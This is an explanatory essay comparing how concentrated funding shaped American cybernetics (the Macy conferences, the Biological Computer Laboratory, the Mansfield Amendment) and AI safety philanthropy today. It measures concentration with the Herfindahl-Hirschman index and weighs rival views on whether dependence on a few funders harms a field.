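# Dependence on a few funders in AI safety and in cybernetics

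## Who paid for cybernetics and who pays for AI safety

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. It took shape in the United States during the 1940s, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in 1948. AI safety is a much younger field of research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Both fields have depended on very few funders. Cybernetics relied on one medical foundation and the research offices of the American armed services, while AI safety has drawn most of its philanthropic money from the fortune of one couple. Cybernetics later lost its funders, so its history is one test of what such reliance does to a field.

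### Cybernetics and its patrons

The central idea of cybernetics is feedback. A thermostat reads the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off, and the new temperature then governs what it does next. In 1943 Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that purposeful behaviour in general could work this way. On their account a scientist could speak of goals without supposing that the future acts on the present. In the same year the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and his younger colleague Walter Pitts published a mathematical account of how a network of nerve cells might produce an idea. Umpleby (2008), in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*, calls both papers landmarks. (Umpleby trained in the field, at Illinois, and writes as one of its members.)

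People with these interests worked in engineering, neurology, mathematics and anthropology, and had no shared department. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation of New York gave them a place to meet. In May 1942 its medical officer, Frank Fremont-Smith, held a small invitation-only meeting on hypnotism and conditioned reflexes, where Rosenblueth's talk on feedback drew more attention than the planned agenda. McCulloch and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson pressed for a second meeting. Fremont-Smith arranged one for March 1946, chaired by McCulloch, and it became the first of ten Macy conferences on cybernetics, the last held in 1953. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Coalescence of Cybernetics* puts the core group at about 20 people, including Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann and the anthropologist Margaret Mead. More than 40 guests also came, most only once.

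*The History of the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation* (Tudico, 2012) explains much of why a medical charity paid for the cybernetics meetings. Kate Macy Ladd, whose family had made its money in shipping and oil, endowed the foundation with $5 million in 1930. In her letter of gift she asked the directors to concentrate on a few problems and to favour work that joined up the medical sciences in an "age of specialization". She also wanted them to care more about "the architecture of ideas" than about buildings and laboratories. Fremont-Smith, who arrived in 1936, turned the foundation's conferences from a series of read papers into informal discussions across disciplines. A meeting of mathematicians and anthropologists on feedback suited both Ladd's letter and Fremont-Smith's format. But the foundation supported cybernetics only through meetings, and the participants stayed in their home disciplines.

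Cybernetics turned to the military to fund its laboratories. The historian Ron Kline names two American laboratories that housed cybernetics research in the 1950s, in a passage from his book *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) that *Technological Innovations* reproduces. One was the Research Laboratory of Electronics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which the Joint Services Electronics Program funded. It housed Wiener's work on communications, McCulloch's work on the nervous system, and a biophysics group. The other was the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) at the University of Illinois. Heinz von Foerster, a Viennese engineer who had edited the proceedings of the later Macy conferences, opened it on 1 January 1958.

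*A Brief History of the BCL* (Müller, 2000) lists 25 grants and contracts that the laboratory received between 1958 and 1974. Seventeen came from the armed services, including eleven from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR). The civilian sponsors included the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and NASA. The list gives no sums, so it shows only how often each sponsor paid. The Air Force and the Navy had enormous budgets at the time for basic research with no military purpose, and according to Müller the laboratory never made anything that the military used or considered valuable. That arrangement lasted until the early 1970s.

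### Donors and grantmakers

"Funder" can mean either the donor, the person or body whose money it is, or the grantmaker, the organisation or official who decides where the money goes. Ladd was the donor for the Macy conferences, but she died in 1945, before the first of them, and the foundation's officers decided how to spend her money. Congress funded the BCL's contracts with taxpayers' money, and officials in the research offices picked the projects.

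A grantmaker's name can also hide the donor. In the 1950s the US Central Intelligence Agency ran secret experiments with LSD and other drugs, and Umpleby reports that some of the money for them passed through the Macy Foundation. That money paid for drug research, not the cybernetics meetings, but anyone who sorted the period's grants by grantmaker would have attributed CIA money to the foundation.

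### AI safety and its funders

Some AI safety researchers work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Others work on control, which means building safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get round them. Others test models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or virology, or study what laws and hardware restrictions could do. Governments and AI companies pay for part of this work, but much of the independent work depends on philanthropy.

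The largest grantmaker in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. It started funding AI safety in 2015 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became independent in June 2017. When it changed its name, it said it wanted to advise many donors rather than mainly one, and it opened its programmes to outside money (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that donors other than Good Ventures gave over $200 million in 2025 across all its causes.

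Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving largely separate the roles of donor and grantmaker, but Good Ventures, the donor, still has a say in what gets funded. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that its staff sometimes find outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to fund, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that a smaller grantmaker keeps for people seeking money, profiles the rest of the field. Some organisations on its list spend a fortune that is easy to trace:

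- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising grants for what it calls AI resilience.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises the giving of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of part-time recommenders; Moskovitz joined as a second donor in 2026.
- Schmidt Sciences spends the money of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt, mostly on academic research.
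- The GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German technology investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026, backs individuals and young organisations.

Others advise donors, pool their money or draw on several sources:

- Longview Philanthropy designs giving strategies for wealthy donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them.
- The Astralis Foundation pools the gifts of more than a dozen donors and concentrates on Asia and Europe.
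- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, under the former BlackRock portfolio manager JueYan Zhang, fills urgent gaps for several donors at once.
- Lightcone Commons, new in July 2026, runs rounds much like SFF's, with Tallinn and Moskovitz among its first donors.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, funds work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems.
- BlueDot Impact, a training organisation with a large grant from Coefficient, makes small, fast grants to newcomers.
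- The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, a long-standing source of small grants, in August 2026.

The FTX Future Fund, once a large funder, no longer exists. It gave out money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX from February 2022 until the exchange collapsed that November. The seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic may also become donors. They have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market listing, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Nobody knows yet how much of that will go to AI safety.

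Several of the funders named above get money from the same donors, so counting them overstates the field's variety. Moskovitz pays for $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its 2026 main round. In other cases, many donors rely on a few grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to give tens of billions of dollars and a tiny number of advisers who can find and vet projects. A recruiter has reason to stress the shortage, but if the description is even roughly right, many new donors could arrive while the same few people keep making the decisions.

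### Concentration, dependence and fragility

Concentration is a matter of how the shares of a field's money are distributed. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists developed for market shares. Write each funder's share as a fraction, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where s₁ is the share of the first funder and n is the number of funders. The index runs from near 0, with many small funders, to 1, with a single one. Suppose a field has three funders with shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. Its index is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of funders, here 1 / 0.54, or about 1.9. So this field is as concentrated as one with slightly fewer than two funders of equal size, although three organisations sign the cheques. There is an intuitive reading of the 0.54 as well: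 pick two of the field's dollars at random, and it is the chance that both came from the same funder.

Measured concentration depends on whether one counts donors or grantmakers. Suppose the 20 per cent grantmaker in the example gets half its money from the donor behind the 70 per cent one. Counting by donor changes the shares to 80, 10 and 10 per cent, raises the index to 0.66 and lowers the effective number to about 1.5, even though the grants are the same.

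A laboratory depends on a funder to the extent that no one else would replace the money. If it gets its whole budget from one foundation but three others are ready to pay, its funding is concentrated but it depends very little on that foundation. Researchers can also depend on one funder for a minor cost, such as telephone charges. In the late 1970s, a National Science Foundation grant let cyberneticians across the United States confer by computer for three years and covered their long-distance telephone charges. When the grant ran out, Umpleby recalls, the universities would not take over the bill, and there was no other funder to pay it.

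In an interview by Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that the work of the research group Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He may well be right, but that would show that Redwood depends on philanthropy, not that it depends on Coefficient in particular. The latter depends on whether other philanthropists would have funded Redwood instead.

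Fragility is how much work stops when a funder leaves. It depends on what the money pays for and how long it lasts. The Macy participants had posts elsewhere, so they would lose a meeting place but not a salary if the conferences ended. At the BCL, research projects paid the students, so someone could lose their wages when a contract expired. Long grants reduce fragility because an organisation with two years left on a three-year grant can look for other money while its staff keep working. The HHI doesn't measure any of this. Two fields can both score 0.54 even if only one has replacement funders available and years of reserves.

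### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1930 | Kate Macy Ladd endows the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation |
| May 1942 | Rosenblueth presents the feedback idea at a Macy meeting |
| 8–9 March 1946 | First of the ten Macy conferences on cybernetics |
| 1948 | Wiener publishes *Cybernetics* |
| 1953 | Tenth and last conference of the series |
| 1 January 1958 | Von Foerster opens the BCL at Illinois |
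| 1964 | A group in Washington founds the American Society for Cybernetics, amid fears of a Soviet lead |
| 1969 | Congress passes the Mansfield Amendment, which limits military research money to work with a demonstrable military use |
| 1976 | The BCL's wind-down is complete |
| 2011 | Tuna and Moskovitz start Good Ventures |
| 2015 | The future Coefficient Giving begins funding AI safety |
| June 2017 | Open Philanthropy becomes an independent organisation |
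| 2019 | SFF begins, with Tallinn's money |
| February–November 2022 | The FTX Future Fund operates |
| 18 November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic lists its shares on the stock market |

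## Four views on what dependence on a few funders does to a field

Writers on funding in cybernetics and AI safety disagree about whether and when dependence on a few funders does harm. Some worry about the harm to a field after a funder leaves, and others about harm while the funder is still supporting it. Some grantmakers reply that new fields often start with a handful of patrons. Two writers on cybernetics attribute its fate mainly to its ideas and its weak place in the universities. These views come from separate debates, some about the history of cybernetics and some about philanthropy and AI.

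### A funder can end a field by leaving

The BCL belonged to the electrical engineering department at Illinois, but the university paid only a fraction of its costs. Müller notes in *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory* that even a secretary's wages had to come out of research money. Outside funding made the lab fairly independent of its department, so von Foerster could employ Gotthard Günther, a philosopher who worked on new kinds of logic, among the engineers. It also left the lab without other support if the grants stopped. The lab's decline began in 1970, after two sympathetic officials at AFOSR lost their positions, and Müller concludes that the decline was "due to a lack of funding only".

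Von Foerster saw the closure as a personal failure because he had not raised more money. Müller says the research was path-breaking and von Foerster kept proposing new projects. He blames the closure on a staff upheaval in Washington and a law aimed at the Vietnam War, which cut off the money for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. A lab with several kinds of sponsor might survive losing one of them to politics.

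Still, "only" may be too strong. Müller also describes the lab as a foreign body in its department from the beginning, and no successor to von Foerster was available. A department that valued the lab might have found both a successor and some money. Even if he is right about the BCL, his explanation of one laboratory may not apply to a whole field.

Lewars (2026) argues in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that philanthropy faces a similar danger today. Lewars advises major donors and runs a fund, and admits the conflict of interest. The essay compares Coefficient Giving's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. Lewars worries more about dependence than about the number of grantmakers, and thinks many of Coefficient's grantees could not find another majority funder if Coefficient stopped funding them. One programme officer's uncertain judgement can then decide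 whether an organisation survives, and a scandal or a collapse in assets at the top would harm all the grantees at once.

Coefficient Giving has itself asked for more funders, though for milder reasons. In its October 2025 appeal, it wrote that other donors could fund good projects that Good Ventures turns down and could correct Coefficient's blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that research, which Coefficient welcomed. Coefficient also wrote that the field needs more money, estimating that philanthropists spend about 20 times as much on climate change as on AI safety.

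Another of its reasons is that a think tank's funders affect how politicians receive its advice, so a right-of-centre group gains from having right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy gains from European ones. Many of Coefficient's top grantees also want no single source to supply more than a minority of their funding, which gives other donors some leverage. If a group will take at most half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from elsewhere lets it accept one more dollar from Good Ventures. With a cap of c, written as a fraction, each outside dollar lets it accept c / (1 − c) dollars, or about 67 cents at a 40 per cent cap. A group at its cap that loses an outside donor also has to turn down Good Ventures money, so it depends on its smaller donors more than its accounts show.

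For these reasons, Coefficient Giving says it can typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. This is its own estimate, made in an appeal to donors, and outsiders can't easily check it. Coefficient also welcomes advisers who work independently of it, such as Longview. Its appeal supports the case for more funders but not the fear of collapse, because Coefficient never argues that AI safety would end without Good Ventures.

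### New fields need a few committed patrons

The best-known defence of concentrated decisions comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that now wants other funders to join it. Karnofsky (2016), who led the organisation at the time, set out its approach in *Hits-based giving*. The approach starts from expected value, the sum of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. A $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000, because 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. Karnofsky was willing to fund work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail. He suspected that a few very large successes account for most of the good that philanthropy does, much as a few companies account for most of a venture capitalist's profit.

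Ordinary peer review works against such bets because a panel tends to approve what most of its members find reasonable. Karnofsky argued that compromise among many people yields defensible grants but seldom extraordinary ones. He therefore wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, and hoped that the best-informed staff member would eventually largely determine the grants for a whole cause. He would not require strong evidence, defer to expert opinion or promise to justify every grant fully in writing, because any of these rules would screen out ideas that other funders had missed.

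He acknowledged that some of his staff were friends of the people they funded, and that a group that talks mostly to itself can become overconfident. His remedies were to disclose the ties to whoever made the decision, look for the best counterarguments and consult staff who had no conflict of interest. But he opposed excluding friends' projects altogether, because the few best projects might be among them.

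The argument's historical cases are impressive. The philanthropist Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill when governments and other funders found it too controversial. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the argument, adds one of the grantmaker's own successes. In 2017 Coefficient Giving began funding David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had struggled to get steady money from traditional sources for its plan to use machine learning in protein design. Baker won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. The page also lists disappointments, such as research on gene drives against malaria that has not yet saved lives. None of the three successes it describes at length is in AI safety.

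The FreakTakes blog essay *Turning risk appetite into impact* goes further and praises concentration itself. It describes how the science philanthropist Warren Weaver built up molecular biology over twenty years with almost no diversification, by picking a few fields and giving them everything they needed. The Macy Foundation also fits this pattern. Pangaro and Temizel (2022), in *Awakening Cybernetics*, describe the aim of its conferences as a common language for researchers from many disciplines, and it is hard to think of a university department that would have paid for that. AI safety began with the same difficulty. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that the field had no specialised degrees or established university programmes, so its funders had to back people without the usual signs of competence.

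Successes are easier to remember than failures. Karnofsky acknowledged this but replied that his examples came from a small pool, since McCormick and the Rockefeller Foundation would have been on any short list of prominent funders in their areas beforehand. That helps a little, but it leaves open how many comparable patrons achieved nothing. A committed patron can also start a field without making it last, since cybernetics, unlike molecular biology, did not become an ordinary university subject.

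Karnofsky's argument also doesn't quite match the way AI safety is funded. He argued for few decision-makers on each grant, which is compatible with many funders in each field. He said he would be more optimistic about a world in which individuals pursue their own ideas than one in which they first reach consensus. Funding becomes concentrated for a different reason: a funder that looks for neglected ideas, and leaves to other funders the work that suits them, will often be the only funder of what it supports. That explains why AI safety had one main funder in 2016, but it is a weaker reason for having one a decade later.

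A better argument for having few funders is the "unilateralist's curse", which Lewars treats as perhaps the most worrying objection to splitting up the money. When several funders can each act alone, a bad project needs approval from only the most optimistic of them. Suppose each funder independently has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. With five funders, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, and with fifteen it is about 79 per cent.

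But having more funders also helps good projects. If each funder wrongly rejects a good project 30 per cent of the time, five independent funders will all reject it only about 0.2 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). Whether more funders are better therefore depends largely on whether the field's bad grants do active harm or merely waste money. Campos and Schiff describe one harm that some people in AI safety have long worried about, which is that work funded for safety may also speed up AI development. Lewars proposes a handful of large funders who consult each other, since a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. Both calculations assume that funders judge independently. If new foundations hire from the same small circle, the added risk and the added protection will both be smaller.

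### Ideas and universities decide whether a field lasts

Stuart Umpleby explains the breakup of the cybernetics movement after the Macy conferences by suggesting that "perhaps it never came together". People stayed in their home disciplines. A few universities set up cybernetics programmes, but these usually closed when their founders retired or died, and established disciplines often saw cross-disciplinary subjects as a threat. Umpleby also thinks the members never agreed on fundamentals. He draws on a dissertation by Eric Dent, who identified eight ways in which the systems sciences departed from classical science, including their treatment of causality, self-organisation and the role of the observer. Each subfield took up a different combination and so developed its own questions, language and methods. The BCL still had its military money when Margaret Mead told the first conference of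 the American Society for Cybernetics that "the whole thing fragmented".

In *Cybernetics*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (1996) is harsher about the ideas themselves, arguing that the field had no subject of its own and seems to have dissolved into other sciences. If cybernetics is the general study of abstract machines, it is the same thing as the mathematics of dynamics or the theory of computation. If it is the study of communication and control, its cases have too little in common, because animals, machines and societies control themselves by quite different mechanisms. They share only very general features, such as the need for feedback and for a channel to carry information, and Shalizi thought other fields had already absorbed these ideas. His example is a book on how nerve cells encode information, which readers would once have hailed as a masterwork of biological cybernetics and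 which now counts as good neuroscience.

In 2021 Shalizi added that this had been "a little harsh", because he had been too optimistic that people already used ideas like feedback wherever they were useful. That brings him closer to Umpleby, who complains that later researchers keep reinventing the key ideas of cybernetics because no university programmes teach them. Something may therefore have been lost when other fields absorbed cybernetics.

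Neither writer argues that money was irrelevant. Shalizi's note does not discuss it, and Umpleby blames the Mansfield Amendment for cutting off the BCL's funds. But their explanations suggest a different order of events from Müller's. A subject with degree courses and permanent posts can draw on university budgets and several public agencies, while one without them needs a patron indefinitely, and patrons eventually stop giving. Dependence on a few funders would then be a result of the field's failure to establish itself, and finding more donors would not correct that failure.

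This should worry AI safety researchers, who have also built much of their field outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says they have escaped some of academia's problems but suggests they may also have lost some of its strengths. Campos and Schiff mention online forums where researchers publish without formal peer review, and nonprofits that train newcomers in place of degree programmes.

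Research in AI safety, however, does not simply follow grants. *A genealogy of AI safety* compares where money and scientific attention have gone and finds that the two rarely coincide. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, gets about 37 times the attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. This is good evidence that philanthropists don't control the field's attention. It does little to show that research can do without money, because AI companies pay for much interpretability research themselves, and that spending does not appear as grants.

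### The danger is the funder's influence while it stays

Critics of Open Philanthropy's role worry more about how its money shapes the field than about the money ending. By 2023 it had granted $330 million to reduce extreme risks from AI, funding training, conferences, fellowships and new organisations. Campos and Schiff write that this large and steady flow let it "express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels". On this view, a rich and reliable funder could be a greater problem than an unreliable one, because fewer people would have reason to seek other funding.

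Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how such influence can sustain itself. Career advice and online forums draw people into a community with shared values. Its members publish forecasts and research papers and run prize competitions, which spread its ideas and attract more members. The FTX Future Fund's grants strengthened this community and its influence on outsiders. The community carried on after the fund collapsed, so if this account is right, a funder can shape a field well after it closes.

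Other critics object to the effect on politics. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that has received money from Open Philanthropy, working in think tanks and government offices. According to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, allies of the "accelerationists", who want faster AI development, believed that such networks were at times influencing Democratic staff in Congress without the staff realising it. These critics take a side in the policy debate, and a fellow's source of pay doesn't prove that the fellow's advice was bad. But their complaint is about the effect on people who never applied for a grant, and a more varied set of donors would not necessarily protect those people.

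Funders can influence a field without giving orders. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Grantmakers also seek out particular projects. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient staff list work that they want someone to start, such as advocacy for better model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI model should behave. They say they receive few promising applications for most of the work they consider desirable. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* adds that Coefficient closed an open call for proposals so that staff had more time for this kind of headhunting. Sympathetic readers can fairly describe this as filling gaps, and critics as setting the agenda. Which description matters more depends on how good the grantmaker's list is.

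Industry funding might leave researchers no freer. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, reports that the sociologist Jenna Burrell and her co-editor Jacob Metcalf think mainstream computer science publishing is itself "constrained by the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists". The BCL, however, depended heavily on the armed services, and Umpleby notes that they paid for research with no connection to a military mission, so a dominant funder does not always dictate the work.

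### Five questions that divide the views

- **What ended cybernetics?** If Müller's explanation extends from the BCL to the whole field, the decline should follow the loss of money. If Umpleby and Shalizi are right, it should have begun while the money was still coming in.
- **How concentrated is AI safety funding?** The fear of a single point of failure loses much of its force if governments, companies and new donors now pay for a large part of the work.
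- **What did the FTX collapse show?** Lasting closures of good projects would support Lewars. A quick recovery would suggest that a field can survive the loss of a large funder, at least when a larger one remains.
- **How far do funders choose the research?** The critics need evidence that researchers would have done different work with other money, since a funder may simply pick people who already agree with it.
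- **Can a lost funder be replaced?** Karnofsky's case for bold patrons is much safer if others step in once an idea has proved itself. If nobody does, a successful bet can still end when its first backer leaves.

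## What happened to cybernetics when its patrons withdrew

American cybernetics lost its two main patrons almost twenty years apart. The Macy Foundation held its last cybernetics conference in 1953, and the Air Force's last grant to the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) ran out in 1972. "Withdrew" fits the Air Force much better than the foundation, which still had plenty of money in 1953, when several of the best-known participants had already stopped coming to its conferences. The BCL's decline began with the loss of its funding, which von Foerster spent years trying to replace.

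### Why the Macy conferences stopped

Kate Macy Ladd gave her foundation about $19 million, including the original $5 million, later gifts and her bequest. The foundation spent it slowly. Tudico puts its spending on grants, conferences and publications between 1930 and 1955 at $5.6 million, or about $224,000 a year. He gives no separate figure for conferences, but the cybernetics series can't have taken much of the total, since it consisted of ten short meetings and the foundation also ran other series on subjects such as liver injury, traumatic shock and ageing.

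According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, Fremont-Smith told the first meeting that every new group was an experiment, and that the foundation would plan more meetings if this one excited its members enough. He also pursued an aim of his own, opening each conference with a reminder that the members needed a common language and appealing to physicists and psychologists at the sixth, in 1949, to work towards a unified science.

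Lawrence Frank, a well-connected social scientist who had heard Rosenblueth speak in 1942, brought the ideas to a wider audience. Just after the second conference, in October 1946, he arranged a public meeting on the same subject under the auspices of the New York Academy of Sciences, with Wiener and McCulloch among the speakers. McCulloch and Bateson had lobbied for the conference series, but Whitaker (2003) suggests that its organisers, Frank and Fremont-Smith, may have done more than anyone else to set it up and keep it going. He makes this suggestion in *The Macy Conferences*, an essay that tries to separate the history of the meetings from the legend.

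Neither the foundation's history nor the society's account gives a reason for stopping at ten meetings. A fixed limit seems unlikely given what Fremont-Smith said at the start, and neither account mentions one. A change of programme is a better candidate, but Tudico dates the foundation's shift from medical research to medical education to the middle and late 1950s, after the last cybernetics meeting. Willard Rappleye, the foundation's president from 1941 to 1965 and dean of medicine at Columbia University for most of that time, led the shift, and Tudico says that conferences remained a staple of the foundation's work. The foundation was not short of money either. Between 1955 and 1965 it allocated $5 million to attract people to academic careers in obstetrics and human reproduction, nearly as much as it had spent on everything in its first 25 years.

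The signs of fading interest are much clearer. Wiener and von Neumann attended none of the last three conferences. McCulloch opened the ninth, in 1952, by complaining that schedule conflicts kept regular members away and that secrecy rules stopped others from presenting their current work. The organisers moved the tenth to Princeton, supposedly for von Neumann's convenience, although he had dropped out by then. Hans-Lukas Teuber, one of the editors of the proceedings, thought the discussion there so empty that he threatened to resign if anyone published it. The others agreed to print only the papers, which appeared two years later. McCulloch, whose job was to summarise what the ten conferences had agreed on, wrote that the members had "learned to know one another a bit better, and to fight fair".

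The group had also struggled to replace the people it lost. Some members wanted the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson to join after his talk in 1947, but others objected, and Erikson himself disliked the attention to machines. Von Neumann pressed for a geneticist and got Max Delbrück, who came once, in 1948. Delbrück later called that meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". (He told this to a historian in the 1960s, and his memory may have sharpened it.)

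The Macy meetings therefore most likely ended because much of the group had lost interest by 1953. Fremont-Smith had offered to continue for as long as the group was keen. This explanation is an inference from how the last meetings went, since nobody seems to have recorded a decision to stop. If it is right, the Macy series gives little support to the idea that a field ends when its funder leaves.

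Von Foerster still lost something when the Macy conferences ended. He had come from Vienna in 1949 with few publications and no doctorate, and Müller writes that the yearly meetings gave him something like an intellectual centre. He looked for a way to carry on their work and eventually built the BCL around that work. In June 1961 the laboratory held a symposium on self-organising systems at Allerton Park in Illinois, which brought together McCulloch, the economist Friedrich Hayek, the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby and the management theorist Stafford Beer. Ashby moved to Illinois as a result. The symposium was the nearest thing to a successor to the Macy conferences, and the laboratory that held it was itself funded by short grants.

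### A society born of the Cold War

American cyberneticians had no society of their own until 1964, eleven years after the last Macy conference, and even then the motive came from outside the field. During the 1960 presidential campaign, politicians talked of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Soon afterwards, Umpleby recalls, people in Washington began to talk of a "cybernetics gap". Some Soviet officials hoped cybernetics would supply the theory they needed to run a planned economy, and their government was funding it generously. Some American officials feared that the United States would fall behind if it didn't do the same.

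The founders of the American Society for Cybernetics came from a luncheon club in Washington. The club's members included Paul Henshaw of the Atomic Energy Commission, Jack Ford of the CIA, Carl Hammer of the computer maker Univac and Douglas Knight of IBM. None of them had belonged to the Macy group. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gave the society a grant to help start the *Journal of Cybernetics*. In 1967 the society held its first conference, at the National Bureau of Standards in Maryland.

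The society, which grew out of fear of a Soviet lead, gave American cyberneticians a place to meet and publish. But it had no money to fund research and soon had problems of its own, so it could not help when the BCL ran out of money. In the early 1970s its officers quarrelled with the journal's publisher, took the dispute to arbitration and lost. The publisher kept the journal and filled it mainly with engineering. In the late 1970s the society held no meetings, and a conflict among its officers led to a rival association in Philadelphia, which lasted a few years. After the two reunited, the society usually had fewer than 400 members.

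### The BCL's 25 grants

Müller's list of the BCL's sponsors also gives the dates of each grant. The table groups the grants by sponsor.

| Sponsor | Grants | Period covered, with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) | 11 | 1962–1972 |
| Other Air Force units | 4 | 1959–1969 |
| Navy | 1 | 1958–1961 |
| Army | 1 | 1968–1969 |
| Public Health Service, including the National Institutes of Health | 2 | 1958–1966 |
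| National Science Foundation | 2 | 1961–1963 |
| Wenner-Gren Foundation | 1 | 1965–1966 |
| NASA | 1 | 1967–1968 |
| US Office of Education | 1 | 1967–1970 |
| POINT Foundation | 1 | 1973–1974 |

Suppose each service or agency counts as one funder. The Air Force then has 15 of the 25 grants, two agencies have two each, and six sponsors have one each:

HHI = (15² + 2² + 2² + 6 × 1²) / 25² = 239 / 625 ≈ 0.38

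That gives an effective number of about 2.6 funders, but the result depends heavily on which agencies are grouped as one funder. If AFOSR and the three other Air Force units on the list count separately, the index falls to 0.23, equivalent to 4.4 equal funders. If the whole Department of Defense counts as one funder, the index rises to 0.48, equivalent to 2.1 equal funders.

How funders should be grouped depends on the risk being considered. A quarrel inside AFOSR threatens only AFOSR's grants, but a law about military research threatens the Army's, the Navy's and the Air Force's together, so for that risk the three are a single funder. Formally separate funders are correlated when the same event would reduce their funding, and the BCL's military sponsors were an extreme case because they all depended on the same act of Congress. These figures count grants, not dollars, and one large contract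 could have outweighed several small ones.

An index for the whole period also doesn't show how the lab's funding changed. In July 1968 the lab had seven grants: three from AFOSR and one each from another Air Force unit, the Army, NASA and the Office of Education. By the end of September 1969 only the Office of Education's grant remained. AFOSR started two new ones on 1 October, bringing the total to three. A year later all three had ended, and the lab had a single project, sponsored by AFOSR. Its index was 1 for the two years when AFOSR was its only sponsor.

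NSF's support ended in 1963 and the Public Health Service's in 1966, while military money was plentiful. These civilian sponsors had not left in protest or in a crisis. Two of the civilian grants had paid for fairly narrow work, such as a study of how the body produces white blood cells. The lab therefore entered 1970 with very few current sponsors, despite having had many.

### The Mansfield Amendment

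Congress, the ultimate donor, then changed the conditions on its money. Within a few weeks of that change, AFOSR, the grantmaker, removed the officials who had been spending some of that money on cybernetics. Accounts of the BCL often treat these two events as one.

Section 203 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121*, enacted on 19 November 1969, barred the Defense Department from spending the money it authorised on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The clause became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield. Its supporters wanted to calm the campuses, where students were protesting against military research and the Vietnam War.

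The strict wording applied only to money for the fiscal year 1970. The next year's act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970), required only a "potential relationship" to a military function in its rules for contractors' independent research. The permanent rule for research projects in general, in the U.S. Code (2011), has the same looser test and leaves the judgement to the Secretary of Defense. Müller writes that the amendment permanently changed the conditions for research support and limited military money to projects that produced results with direct military applications. Both claims go further than the text of the law. The strict test was soon replaced by a milder one, and even the strict test required only a relationship to a military function, not a usable result. Officials may have stayed cautious for longer than the law required.

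Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), checked how the services applied the clause. Its *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship of Research*, sent to Mansfield in June 1970, reports that the services reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. Of these, 220 were due to receive a total of $8.8 million in fiscal 1970, about 2 per cent of the research budget. The $8.8 million understates the loss, because the services paid for long projects a year at a time. The Air Force dropped 72 projects, saving $3.9 million that year, after it had already put nearly $19 million into them.

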